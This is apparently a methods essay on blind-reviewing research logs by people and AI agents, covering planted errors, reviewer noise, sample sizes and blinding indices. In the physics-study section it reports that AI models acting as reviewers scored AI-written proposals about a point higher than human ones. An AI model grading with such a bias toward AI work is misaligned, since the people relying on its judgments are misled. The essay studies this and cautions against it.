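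The organizers start with two logs from trial runs on questions outside the main 12, one by a person and one by an agent. Each log needs a good decision that the organizers can replace with a bad one without changing anything else. For example, the researcher might have seen very different results from two random seeds and concluded that the evidence was too weak. In the altered version, the researcher sees the same results but concludes that the method works. The final interpretation is the easiest place to plant a mistake, because no later experiment depends on it. The organizers add the mistake before converting the logs, so that its style doesn't stand out.

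Every reviewer also reads a seventh log, placed somewhere in the middle of the set. One partner in each pair gets the sound version and the other gets the spoiled one. This adds 16 reviews, or about 17% more reading.

The reviewers' written reasons will probably be more informative than their scores. Eight people read a spoiled version, and if seven of them point out the mistake, the reviewers can clearly spot that kind of error. With only eight scores on each side, the spoiled versions would have to average about 2.4 points lower for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming the reviewer noise used below. The organizers leave these logs out of the main comparison and should tell reviewers in advance that the set may include material for checking the review process.

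*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier measurement method with the same kind of safeguard. The method included cases with a known effect, to check that it could detect one, and compared two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference had to be noise. In the running example, the second check would mean having reviewers grade two runs by the same agent on every question as if they were rival arms. That would need another 12 logs and 48 reviews, which is probably too much work for a study of this size.

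### How much reviewers disagree

*TASTE* gives an idea of how noisy expert judgments of research can be. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 short proposals, and four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

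| Agreement with the other pair | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |
| Preferences held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. Discussion without this filter didn't raise agreement. Baig and colleagues think discussion still contributed, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%. But the 59% and 68% figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

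The filter also left only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, and three of the ten researchers contributed none of those 65. Filtering was reasonable for *TASTE*, which aimed to build a test from cases where experts agree, but a comparison of people and agents needs a score for every log. If reviewers felt more confident about logs that resembled their own work, dropping the uncertain reviews could favor the human arm. The running example therefore records confidence but keeps every review in the main analysis.

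Agreement may be somewhat better for whole logs. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, experts ranked six attempts at the same task without knowing which model had produced each transcript. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.30, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The team had chosen tasks on which two AI judges disagreed, which may have made the ranking harder. But four of the six attempts came from different stages of one model's training, and any large differences in quality would have made it easier.

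A finding of no difference is hard to interpret when reviewers' judgments are noisy. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare AI proposals with reworded human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The team attributed this mostly to noise, because the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. The proposals may have been equally good, or the reviewers may have missed a real difference.

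### What discussion would do to the blinding

Discussion can correct mistakes. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements from conversation transcripts. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. The most common causes it identified were different expectations about what would work (23%) and different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count (21%). Talking may not settle disagreements like these, and the people running a study have no reason to want every reviewer to adopt the most persuasive reviewer's view.

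Misreading is probably a bigger problem with a log that takes hours to read than with a proposal of about 280 words. But if reviewers of a log talk to each other, one may say that the author is obviously an agent. The other then knows or suspects it too, and any label effect can influence both scores. Their guesses about authorship are also no longer independent, which makes the blinding harder to test. If two reviewers discuss a question on which they read different logs, they will discover that the study has two logs per question.

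The organizers can get some of the benefit of a conversation between reviewers without holding one. When two reviewers' written reasons contradict each other on a fact, such as whether the researcher ran a second seed, an organizer sends both of them the relevant log entry. Each reviewer can then revise their score without consulting the other. The organizers keep the original scores and report them alongside the revised ones.

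If they want a full discussion anyway, it should come after reviewers have submitted their scores and authorship guesses, and the main analysis should use the scores submitted before the discussion. The discussion may still turn into a debate about authorship, because reviewers will have just guessed who wrote the logs.

### How many questions and reviewers

To see how noise limits the study, consider the difference between the human log's score and the AI log's score on one question. It depends partly on how good those two logs happen to be and partly on which reviewers read them. Averaging over many questions reduces both kinds of noise. If the differences on T questions are independent, then:

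Variance of the mean human–AI difference = 2(s_L² + s_E²/k)/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of questions, each with one human log and one AI log | 12 |
| k | Number of reviewers per log | 4 |
| s_L | How much logs in the same arm vary in true quality, after allowing for the difficulty of the question (standard deviation) | 1.0 point |
| s_E | How much reviewers' scores for the same log vary (standard deviation) | 1.6 points |

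The average of k reviews of one log has a variance of s_L² + s_E²/k. The sample-size formula doubles this variance because each question has two logs. It adapts a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for comparing two language models on the same questions, with multiple reviews of a log replacing a model's repeated answers to a question.

With the running example's numbers, the variance is 2 × (1.0 + 2.56/4)/12 = 0.273, so the standard error is 0.52 points. With 12 questions, the average difference is significant if it is at least 2.20 standard errors from zero. For the study to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be about 0.88 standard errors larger, or 3.08 in total. The smallest difference the study can reliably detect is therefore about 3.08 × 0.52, or 1.6 points on the ten-point scale.

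Miller uses a multiplier of 2.80, which suits tests with hundreds of questions. Here it would give 1.5 points, which is slightly too low because 12 questions give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Questions | Reviewers per log | Logs | Reviews | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 24 | 96 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 24 | 192 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 2 | 48 | 96 | 1.3 |
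| 24 | 4 | 48 | 192 | 1.1 |

A gap of 1.6 points is large, twice the 0.8-point lead that AI ideas had on novelty in the 2024 study of proposals by Si and colleagues. The running example would detect a true difference of 0.8 points less than a third of the time, and would need about 42 questions to detect it 80% of the time. A nonsignificant result therefore wouldn't rule out a gap that would matter to someone choosing between a person and an agent.

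Extra reviewers help less and less, because they can't remove the variation between logs. With 12 questions, the smallest detectable difference would still be about 1.3 points even with unlimited reviewers.

Published advice conflicts on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item, because in their simulations a fixed number of ratings gave more stable results when spread over more texts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best balance depends on the measure, and that extra items help more when the measure records only which side won each item.

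The right balance between questions and reviewers depends largely on the cost of adding a question, which takes a week of someone's work in research, whereas another text to translate is almost free. Under the formula above, the most cost-effective number of reviewers per log is s_E/s_L multiplied by the square root of the cost of a log divided by the cost of a review. In the running example, a human log costs $6,000 and an AI log about $1,040, or $3,520 on average. If a review takes three hours at $150 an hour, or $450, the best number is 1.6 × √(3,520/450), or about 4.5, so four reviewers per log is sensible. With more money, the organizers should add questions and keep four or five reviewers per log.

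These results depend on the guesses for s_L and s_E. Together, they imply that scores from single reviews have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. In the 2025 execution study by Si and colleagues, in which people carried out human and AI ideas, the standard deviations on the five main measures ranged from 1.5 to 2.1. The guesses also imply that two reviewers would agree on which of two logs is better about 59% of the time, which is between the early *TASTE* figure and the figure for ranked transcripts. But nobody knows how much of the variation in scores comes from logs and how much from reviewers. If s_L were 1.5 instead of 1.0, the smallest detectable difference would rise to 2.1 points. A pilot with a few logs and several reviewers would give better estimates.

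The formula makes three other assumptions:

- **The questions are independent.** If five of the 12 are about filtering training data, an agent that happens to be good at filtering gains on all five, and the study has less information than it seems to.
- **Both arms vary equally.** If agents' logs vary more than people's, the organizers should replace 2s_L² with the sum of the two arms' variances.
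- **Reviewers have no lasting preference for one arm's way of working.** Some reviewers may like long, methodical logs whoever wrote them, and the balanced assignment doesn't cancel this.

The last assumption is probably false. If reviewers' personal preferences for one arm over the other had a standard deviation of 1 point, the smallest detectable difference would be about 1.8 points with 16 reviewers and about 2.2 points with four.

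*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* estimated that a typical design at a major language-processing conference in 2019, with 100 items and three raters per item, could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This is another reason to treat 1.6 points as optimistic.

### Counting questions, not reviews

The organizers can't analyze the 96 reviews in the running example as independent results, because the four reviews of each log concern the same piece of work. If an agent happens to have a bad run, all four scores will tend to be low, and counting that run four times makes the evidence against agents look stronger than it is.

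The execution study shows how much this can matter. Si and colleagues analyzed the same scores twice, first treating each of the 181 reviews as a separate result and then averaging the scores for each of the 43 projects.

| Measure | p-value over 181 reviews | p-value over 43 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.21 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 0.01 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 0.01 | 0.266 |
| Overall | 0.01 | 0.175 |

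When each review counted as one data point, human ideas scored significantly higher (p < 0.05) on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and on soundness, which the project-level table leaves out. When each project counted as one data point, no difference was significant. The review-level test was only for higher human scores, while the project-level test was for a difference in either direction. That explains only a small part of the change, because testing in both directions would double a p-value of 0.01 to 0.02, which is still significant.

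In the running example, treating the 96 reviews as independent would understate the standard error, giving 0.39 instead of 0.52 if all the questions were equally hard. When no difference existed, the study would then report a significant one about one time in seven instead of one time in 20. Miller found a much larger understatement on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

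The organizers should instead average the four scores for each log, subtract the AI log's average from the human log's, and test whether the 12 differences average zero. Both logs in a pair address the same question, so its difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out in the subtraction.

This simple test ignores that each reviewer's scores appear in six of the 12 differences. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis tracked each rater's behavior from item to item. For one dataset and measure, the best number of raters per item increased from 40 to 100. The organizers should therefore also fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between questions, logs and reviewers together. It can include each reviewer's severity and preference for one arm, but six scores per reviewer will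 give only a rough estimate of either.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* used a model of this kind to test whether experts sided with one AI judge over another. The experts did so in 63% of disputed cases. This result would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, if the study's 76 rankings had been treated as independent votes. But the rankings covered only ten tasks, and the p-value was 0.109 once the model allowed for differences between tasks.

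## Testing whether reviewers could tell who did the work

Once the 16 reviewers in the running example have submitted their scores, the organizers need to know whether converting the logs hid who wrote them. The simplest way to find out is to ask the reviewers to guess who wrote each log. Medical researchers have the same problem when they try to keep patients from knowing whether they received a drug or a placebo. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) point out in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* that most trials never measure how well the blinding worked.

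### Guessing the authors of 32 physics proposals

The closest published test, *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), used one-page proposals for eight research projects. For each project, a specialist wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a plan without AI, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same material. This gave 8 human and 24 AI proposals. The models wrote theirs in mid-2025, with only one attempt per proposal.

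All the proposals had the same four headings and a method section of at most five steps and 300 words. ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar mistakes in the human proposals, with instructions to change the content as little as possible. Four faculty members and senior postdocs then read all 32 proposals. For each one, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, planning of resources, and feasibility. Nobody told them how many proposals were by AI.

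Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same task. The team also tested a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had Codex 5.5 Pro work in the opposite order, scoring first and guessing afterwards.

| Reviewer | AI proposals recognized | Human proposals recognized | Average score, AI proposals | Average score, human proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 79% | 72% | 3.51 | 3.52 |
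| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Codex 5.5 Pro (scores first) | 100% | 100% | 4.51 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The human reviewers did much better than chance, but their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They recognized 84% of ChatGPT's proposals, 81% of DeepSeek's and 72% of Claude's.

The reviewers gave the human and AI proposals almost identical scores. DeepSeek's proposals scored highest (3.74) and ChatGPT's lowest (3.25), with the human ones in between, and the reviewers preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects. The AI proposals were weakest on feasibility (3.24). Liu and colleagues also found that the AI proposals had the largest lead where the human plan was weak, with a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI lead. The correlation is this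 strong partly because the AI lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically raises it.

The AI reviewers scored the AI proposals about a point higher than the human proposals, except for Sonnet 4.6, whose gap was half a point. Liu and colleagues call this a bias toward AI writing. The models don't seem to favor their own company's proposals, since both Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave ChatGPT's the highest scores. The higher scores might reflect real strengths that the human reviewers missed. But human and AI reviewers gave the human proposals nearly the same scores and disagreed only about the AI proposals, so a study comparing people with agents shouldn't replace its human reviewers with a model.

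The equal scores from the human reviewers are weak evidence that they graded fairly. They guessed whether each proposal came from a human or an AI before they scored it, and a reviewer who has just labeled a proposal "AI" may grade it differently. Only an AI model scored first and guessed afterward. The four human reviewers were also co-authors of the study, so they knew what it was testing.

Reviewers of research logs might guess better than the physicists did, because a log contains far more clues than a 300-word plan, or worse, because the physicists could compare four proposals on each project, three of them by AI, and no reviewer in the running example reads two logs on one question. The physicists' proposals had also received only a light correction. In Si and colleagues' small test, where a model had rewritten every proposal, experts were right just half the time. The two studies used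 different fields, models and reviewers, so the rewriting may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

### The clues that reviewers named

Liu and colleagues asked reviewers to explain their guesses:

| Reviewers | Signs of an AI author | Signs of a human author |
|---|---|---|
| People | Text that looked "too clean"; a tight, template-like five-step plan; no citations; unrealistic or round-number timelines; irrelevant methods and tools; machine-learning buzzwords | Citations with authors and years, including self-citations; odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs"; a narrow, feasible scope; "we"; details suggesting a particular institute |
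| AI models | The same five-phase template; impersonal prose with repeated sentence patterns; generic choices of data; exhaustive lists of tools; timelines in round months; a standard step for managing risk; generic outputs such as a "public white paper" | Specific papers; concrete ranges for parameters; unusual jargon; cautious steps, such as checking a method on simulations before using real data |

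Correcting the grammar left most of these clues in place. In a project on whether certain fields could have driven the expansion of the early universe, the goal in the human proposal began with "This internship", and the work was scheduled to take 12 to 16 weeks. The schedules in the three AI proposals were 12, 15 and 20 months long, and ChatGPT's also included a journal submission and a conference talk. Regardless of the prose, a reviewer could tell from these plans which author was planning a real summer internship.

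Human reviewers often interpreted the same feature in opposite ways, one as a sign of a human author and another as a sign of AI. One guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans," although nobody had said how many humans there were. The two larger models named much the same clues and made no mistakes, but 32 proposals are too few to prove that they can identify authors reliably in general.

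### Recognizing AI work in prose, office documents and code

Some people are very good at recognizing AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested readers on 300 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by people and half by AI. On the first 60, four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, recognized 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. Five readers who often used the models for writing recognized 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled only about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

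Having a model paraphrase the AI articles to disguise them had little effect on how well the readers, as a group, could identify them. Giving OpenAI's o1-pro a guide to the clues readers used and telling it to avoid them also had little effect on the group, although those articles fooled one of the five readers every time. The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also mentioned grammar, originality and the style of quotations.

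Reviewers of machine-learning research probably resemble the experienced readers, because many of them use language models every day. The articles came from models that are now almost two years old, and newer models may write differently, but readers have also had more practice. Readers who correctly identified paraphrased articles as AI-written mentioned typical AI words in 88% of their explanations, compared with 70% for the same model's unparaphrased articles. This is a particular concern for style normalization, because a model that rewrites the human logs may likewise add the words that experienced readers associate with AI.

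Graders may also recognize AI work in longer professional tasks. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals in 44 occupations, experts ranked unlabeled work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. The team removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone. They acknowledge that experts may still have identified the models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They don't estimate how often graders recognized a model. GDPval's best-known result is that experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Recognizing the AI's work may have affected those ratings by an unknown amount.

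In code, most of the clues are in what agents write about their changes. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 software projects, removed the lines that name an AI tool, and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one commit of each kind, the best program picked out the agent's 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people in the same projects. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size with messages of similar length, the figure for Claude Code fell from 86% to 60%. Using the code changes alone, it was 53%.

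This is encouraging for the common record, which limits the number of words per entry. But the programs looked at one commit at a time, whereas reviewers will read whole logs.

Small traces of a tool can undo much of this work. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, often adds a line crediting a co-author and another that reads "Initial plan." When Horikawa and colleagues left those lines in, the program's success on commits of similar size rose from 74% to 91%. *AgenTag* (2026), which identifies who wrote pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project), found that conclusions could reverse if the team removed the tools' markers too late in its analysis. The organizers should therefore remove each harness's automatic messages as well as its name.

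Agents also have habits that distinguish them from one another. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a program to identify which of five agents had submitted a pull request, and it was right about 97% of the time. OpenAI's Codex stood out for commit messages of several lines, Cursor for bullet points and links, and Claude Code for many comments and conditional statements in its code. Ghaleb included no human work, so the 97% doesn't measure how well anyone can tell agents from people, but it suggests that a reviewer who uses a study's agent at work might recognize it. Consistent with this, Horikawa and colleagues' best program did little better than chance on Claude Code (52%) when it had trained only on other agents.

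### Which clues would survive in a normalized log

Style normalization removes some clues about authorship and adds others to the logs in both arms. If the rewriting model uses the word "crucial" in every log, reviewers can no longer use that word to tell agents from people.

| Clue | Would it still separate the two arms? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and standard phrases | No, if the organizers find them all | Reviewers don't need them. |
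| Typing errors, tone, "we," bullet points | Mostly not | One model rewrites both arms in one style. |
| Typical AI words and sentence patterns | Probably not | They may appear in both arms. |
| Length of notes | Mostly not | Each entry has a word limit. |
| Specialist jargon and details of a workplace | Partly | Organizers can replace a nickname with the standard term, but a specific method has to stay. |
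| References to particular papers | Partly | Both arms receive the same ten papers, but a person may know others. |
| Long lists of tools, ambitious plans, unrealistic schedules | Yes | They are research decisions. |
| Number of experiments, and how long the researcher persists | Yes | The organizers decided to keep them. |
| A cautious check before an expensive experiment | Yes | It is a large part of what reviewers grade. |

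Wang and colleagues suggest another clue that would survive blinding. They designed some of their tests around the view that agents follow human instructions too closely. That view was a premise of the tests, not a finding about how reviewers recognize AI work, but reviewers who share it will probably guess "AI" when a log shows this habit.

Before the review begins, the organizers can check for leaks by giving converted trial logs to a strong language model and asking it to guess each log's author and explain its guesses. They can fix any leftover phrases or formatting differences it cites, but should leave research decisions unchanged. A model may detect things people would miss, so a correct guess doesn't mean the reviewers will guess correctly.

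### How to ask for the guess

Reviewers in the running example guess who did the work only after scoring all their logs. If they guessed after each one, they would start trying to identify the author of the next while scoring it. Because they may have read the first log many hours earlier, they can reopen the logs and their own notes before guessing.

The form asks about one log at a time:

1. Who do you think did this research: a person, an AI agent, or don't know?
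2. If you answered "don't know," which would you choose if you had to?
3. How confident are you, from 1 (pure guess) to 5 (certain)?
4. What in the log made you think so?
5. When did you first suspect this: before you finished scoring, after you finished, or only when we asked?

The "don't know" option is controversial. Petroff and colleagues advise against it because how often people choose it depends on the wording and on who is asking. In their heart trial, 29% of patients at one hospital chose it, compared with 72% at another, although both hospitals used the same procedure. But they admit that without this option, people who dislike guessing may leave the question blank.

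Asking reviewers who answer "don't know" to guess afterwards gives the organizers both answers and helps them check whether "don't know" was honest. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) includes a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug that used this method. At first, 253 participants said they didn't know what they had received, and 246 of them then made a guess. Among these, 48% of those taking the drug and 44% of those taking the placebo guessed the drug. The similar percentages suggest that most of these participants really didn't know.

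Some trials combine the guess and the confidence rating in one question. *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, for example, used five statements ranging from a strong belief that the treatment was fake to a strong belief that it was real. This saves a question, but someone then has to decide how much a strong belief should count compared with a weak one. Asking for the guess and the confidence rating separately avoids that decision.

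High confidence doesn't mean a reviewer recognized the author. The inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues performed close to chance, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The experienced readers averaged only slightly higher, at 4.39.

The written reasons reviewers gave for their guesses are more useful. A reviewer might write "the log contained a Codex error message," "nobody runs 40 experiments in a week by hand," or "the conclusions were too careless for a professional." The first points to a fault in the conversion, and the second to a working habit that the organizers chose to keep. The third may come from a reviewer who saw no clue to the author and simply expected agents to do worse research. If agents did do worse research, such guesses would often be correct, which is one reason not to adjust scores based on the guesses. Whoever sorts the reasons into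 these groups shouldn't know which guesses were right.

### The blinding index

The running example uses an index that the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. The organizers calculate it separately for the AI logs and the human logs:

Blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers

"Don't know" answers count only in the total, so they move the index toward 0. The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if there are as many correct guesses as incorrect ones, and −1 if every guess is wrong.

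For the human reviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues, who had to choose one or the other, the calculation is:

- AI proposals: 79% − 21% = 58%, or 0.58
- Human proposals: 72% − 28% = 44%, or 0.44

If uncertain reviewers are equally likely to guess either way, the 0.58 can be read as reviewers recognizing the author 58% of the time and guessing at random the other 42%. Half of those guesses would be right, giving 58% + 21% = 79% correct. But Petroff and colleagues argue that uncertain reviewers often favor one answer. Someone who thinks most of the proposals are by AI will lean toward that answer when unsure.

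The physicists may have tended to guess "AI" regardless of who wrote the proposal. Based on the percentages, they guessed "AI" in about 85 of 128 judgments, or 66%. If they had guessed "AI" at random 66% of the time, without recognizing any author's work, the index would still have been about 0.33 for the AI proposals and −0.33 for the human ones.

Petroff and colleagues propose an index that avoids this problem. It is the share of AI work that reviewers call AI, minus the share of human work that they call AI. Random guessing gives 0, whichever answer reviewers favor. For the physicists it is 79% − 28%, or 0.51, so they recognized many authors and weren't just guessing "AI" often. When the organizers split "don't know" answers equally between the two options, this index is the average of Bang's two indices.

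The running example has 48 reviews in each arm. These invented results show why the organizers should report all three numbers:

| What happened | AI logs: correct, incorrect, don't know | Human logs: correct, incorrect, don't know | Index, AI logs | Index, human logs | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little recognition | 18, 16, 14 | 17, 17, 14 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Some recognition | 28, 12, 8 | 24, 14, 10 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
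| Strong recognition | 40, 5, 3 | 38, 6, 4 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Every log looks like an agent's | 38, 4, 6 | 4, 38, 6 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.00 |

The last row could happen if the rewriting model made all the logs sound like AI. Reviewers would then be unable to tell the arms apart, and any allowance or penalty they applied to AI work would affect both arms about equally. Someone who saw only the index for the AI logs would wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed. An acupuncture trial in the paper by Muñoz Laguna and colleagues shows the same pattern. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, as did 19 of the 21 who received a fake version.

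### Why overall accuracy misleads

The percentage of correct guesses can be misleading when most of the proposals come from one kind of author. In the physics study, human reviewers guessed correctly about 99 times out of 128, or 77%. But 24 of the 32 proposals were by AI, so a reviewer who guessed "AI" every time would have scored 75%.

Despite that comparison, the physicists had some ability to recognize who wrote a proposal. They were right about 72% of the human proposals, while a reviewer who called everything AI would have been wrong about all of them.

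Overall accuracy can rank reviewers in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized 16 of the 24 AI proposals and all 8 human ones, so it was right 75% of the time, slightly less often than the human reviewers. But the share of AI proposals it called AI exceeded the share of human proposals it called AI by 0.67, compared with 0.51 for the physicists.

Half the logs in the running example are by agents, so reviewers would be right about 50% of the time whether they guessed at random or called every log AI. The organizers couldn't tell from overall accuracy alone whether reviewers tended to favor one answer.

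### What a study can claim at different values

No accepted cut-off separates successful from failed blinding. Some medical researchers consider blinding acceptable when Bang's index is below 0.2, others when it is below 0.3. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a study of chiropractic treatment, used 0.30. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, who include Bang, describe these limits as ad hoc, warn against relying on them too much, and recommend reporting the estimates with confidence intervals.

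In a study the size of the running example, the intervals would be too wide for a cut-off to be much use. If every reviewer chose a side and the 48 answers in an arm were independent, an index of 0 would have a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.28. The real interval would be wider because the four guesses about each log aren't independent. The study would be too small to distinguish an index of 0.15 from one of 0.35, though they fall on opposite sides of a 0.3 cut-off.

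**Values near 0 in both arms** suggest that few reviewers recognized the author. If the interval also excludes large values, the label effect probably explains little of the difference in scores. Medical studies show that values this low are possible for short pieces of work. In a 2023 trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyzed, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations of ultrasound scans, made by either an AI or a sonographer. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, from about 1,750 answers in each arm, and the cardiologists chose "don't know" 43% of the time. A research log contains many more clues to its author, so values this low would be surprising.

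**Middling values**, like those in the second row of the invented results, mean that reviewers recognized some of the authors. The organizers can still report which arm scored higher, but they should say that the label effect may account for part of the gap. A label effect of 0.2 points on the average score could explain most of a 0.3-point lead, but would hardly change the meaning of a 2-point lead.

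When the index is middling, the organizers can also check which logs and reviewers account for the recognition. If all four reviewers of one log mention the same leftover error message, the organizers can report the comparison with and without that question. If a few reviewers recognized nearly every author while the rest were guessing, the average index describes neither group well. It also helps to know when reviewers became suspicious, because a suspicion that arose only when they were asked to guess can't have affected the scores.

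**High values in both arms** mean that the study was close to an open review. Its organizers can report how experts rated the work when they could usually tell who had done it, but they shouldn't attribute the difference in scores to research judgment alone. In an extreme case, the three strongest AI reviewers in the physics study recognized every author, so their one-point preference for AI proposals could reflect the quality of the plans, a liking for AI prose, or a preference for work they knew was by AI.

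A reviewer can recognize an agent's log and still grade it fairly, so high values don't prove that the scores are biased. The physicists recognized most of the AI proposals and gave them the same average score as the human ones. They may have ignored authorship, or their beliefs about it may have changed the scores enough to cancel out a real difference in quality. We can't tell which from their guesses.

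## Separating bias from a real difference in quality

The open review by Kirgis and colleagues shows how far the evidence can separate poor research from a bias against AI without any blinding.

### A study whose graders knew

The study's two research questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was whether a language model's personas can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data, have become less accurate because the data have changed.

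An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 of credit for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. Each original paper's lead author then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, and knew that an AI had written it.

| Grade | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
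| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Grader's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons for choosing these graders. The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge in detail whether the agent had made progress. A conference reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question might not be able to tell whether a finding is correct, new and useful. A company might also use agents in a similar way, with a researcher handing over a project and then deciding whether the result helps.

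They also acknowledge that the graders might be biased. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to questions they had already answered. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the experiments, 12 collaborators, including the man who graded the personas paper, predicted the outcome. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept.

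They replied that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality." They released the reviews and other materials, except those that would reveal the still-unpublished paper, and invited other experts to judge for themselves.

### Whether the failures were unambiguous

Some of the faults don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The TabPFN paper tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which doesn't follow from a few failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detection method it recommended instead scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

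During the project, the agent also sent its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections, including that the agent had hand-picked the traits in the personas paper. But it usually returned a "weak reject," which is milder than either expert's verdict. Kirgis and colleagues think the AI reviewer was too generous, but the experts' knowledge of the field or bias could also explain the difference. We also don't know whether this reviewer would have recognized a good paper, since it read only bad ones. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, but Zhang and colleagues warn against trusting that tool on its own.

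One comment suggests that a grader compared the agent's work with his own. He wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper," in an aside he said he would leave out of a real review. He wanted the agent to connect its work to a particular theory of personas and to search for traits automatically, but its instructions mentioned neither. The graders also gave the agent credit. The TabPFN grader called the honesty of the agent's paper commendable, and both graders found the agent's first hypotheses similar to their own.

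A 4 on the six-point scale is a borderline accept, so bias alone could explain the rejections only if it had lowered the personas paper's score by two points and the TabPFN paper's by three. That is hard to believe when the errors are this plain. The reply is therefore a convincing defense of the verdict that neither paper was good enough for a leading conference.

The study is much less convincing as a measure of how far agents are behind people, because it had no human baseline. A bias of half a point or a full point wouldn't change a rejection, but it could decide which group scores higher in a study comparing averages.

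### Label, taste and quality

Besides the label effect, reviewers may be biased for or against a style, whoever they think wrote it. The personas grader called the agent's prose "dense and heavily hedged," and he would presumably have disliked it in a human paper too. This is partly a matter of taste, but such prose is also a real fault if readers can't work out what the researcher found.

Two experiments can separate bias from a real difference in quality. One changes only the label on a log, and the other rewrites the log in a different style but keeps the same decisions.

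| What moves the score | Example | Does changing the label change the score? | Does changing the style change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect | A reviewer trusts a surprising result less because an agent reported it. | Yes | No |
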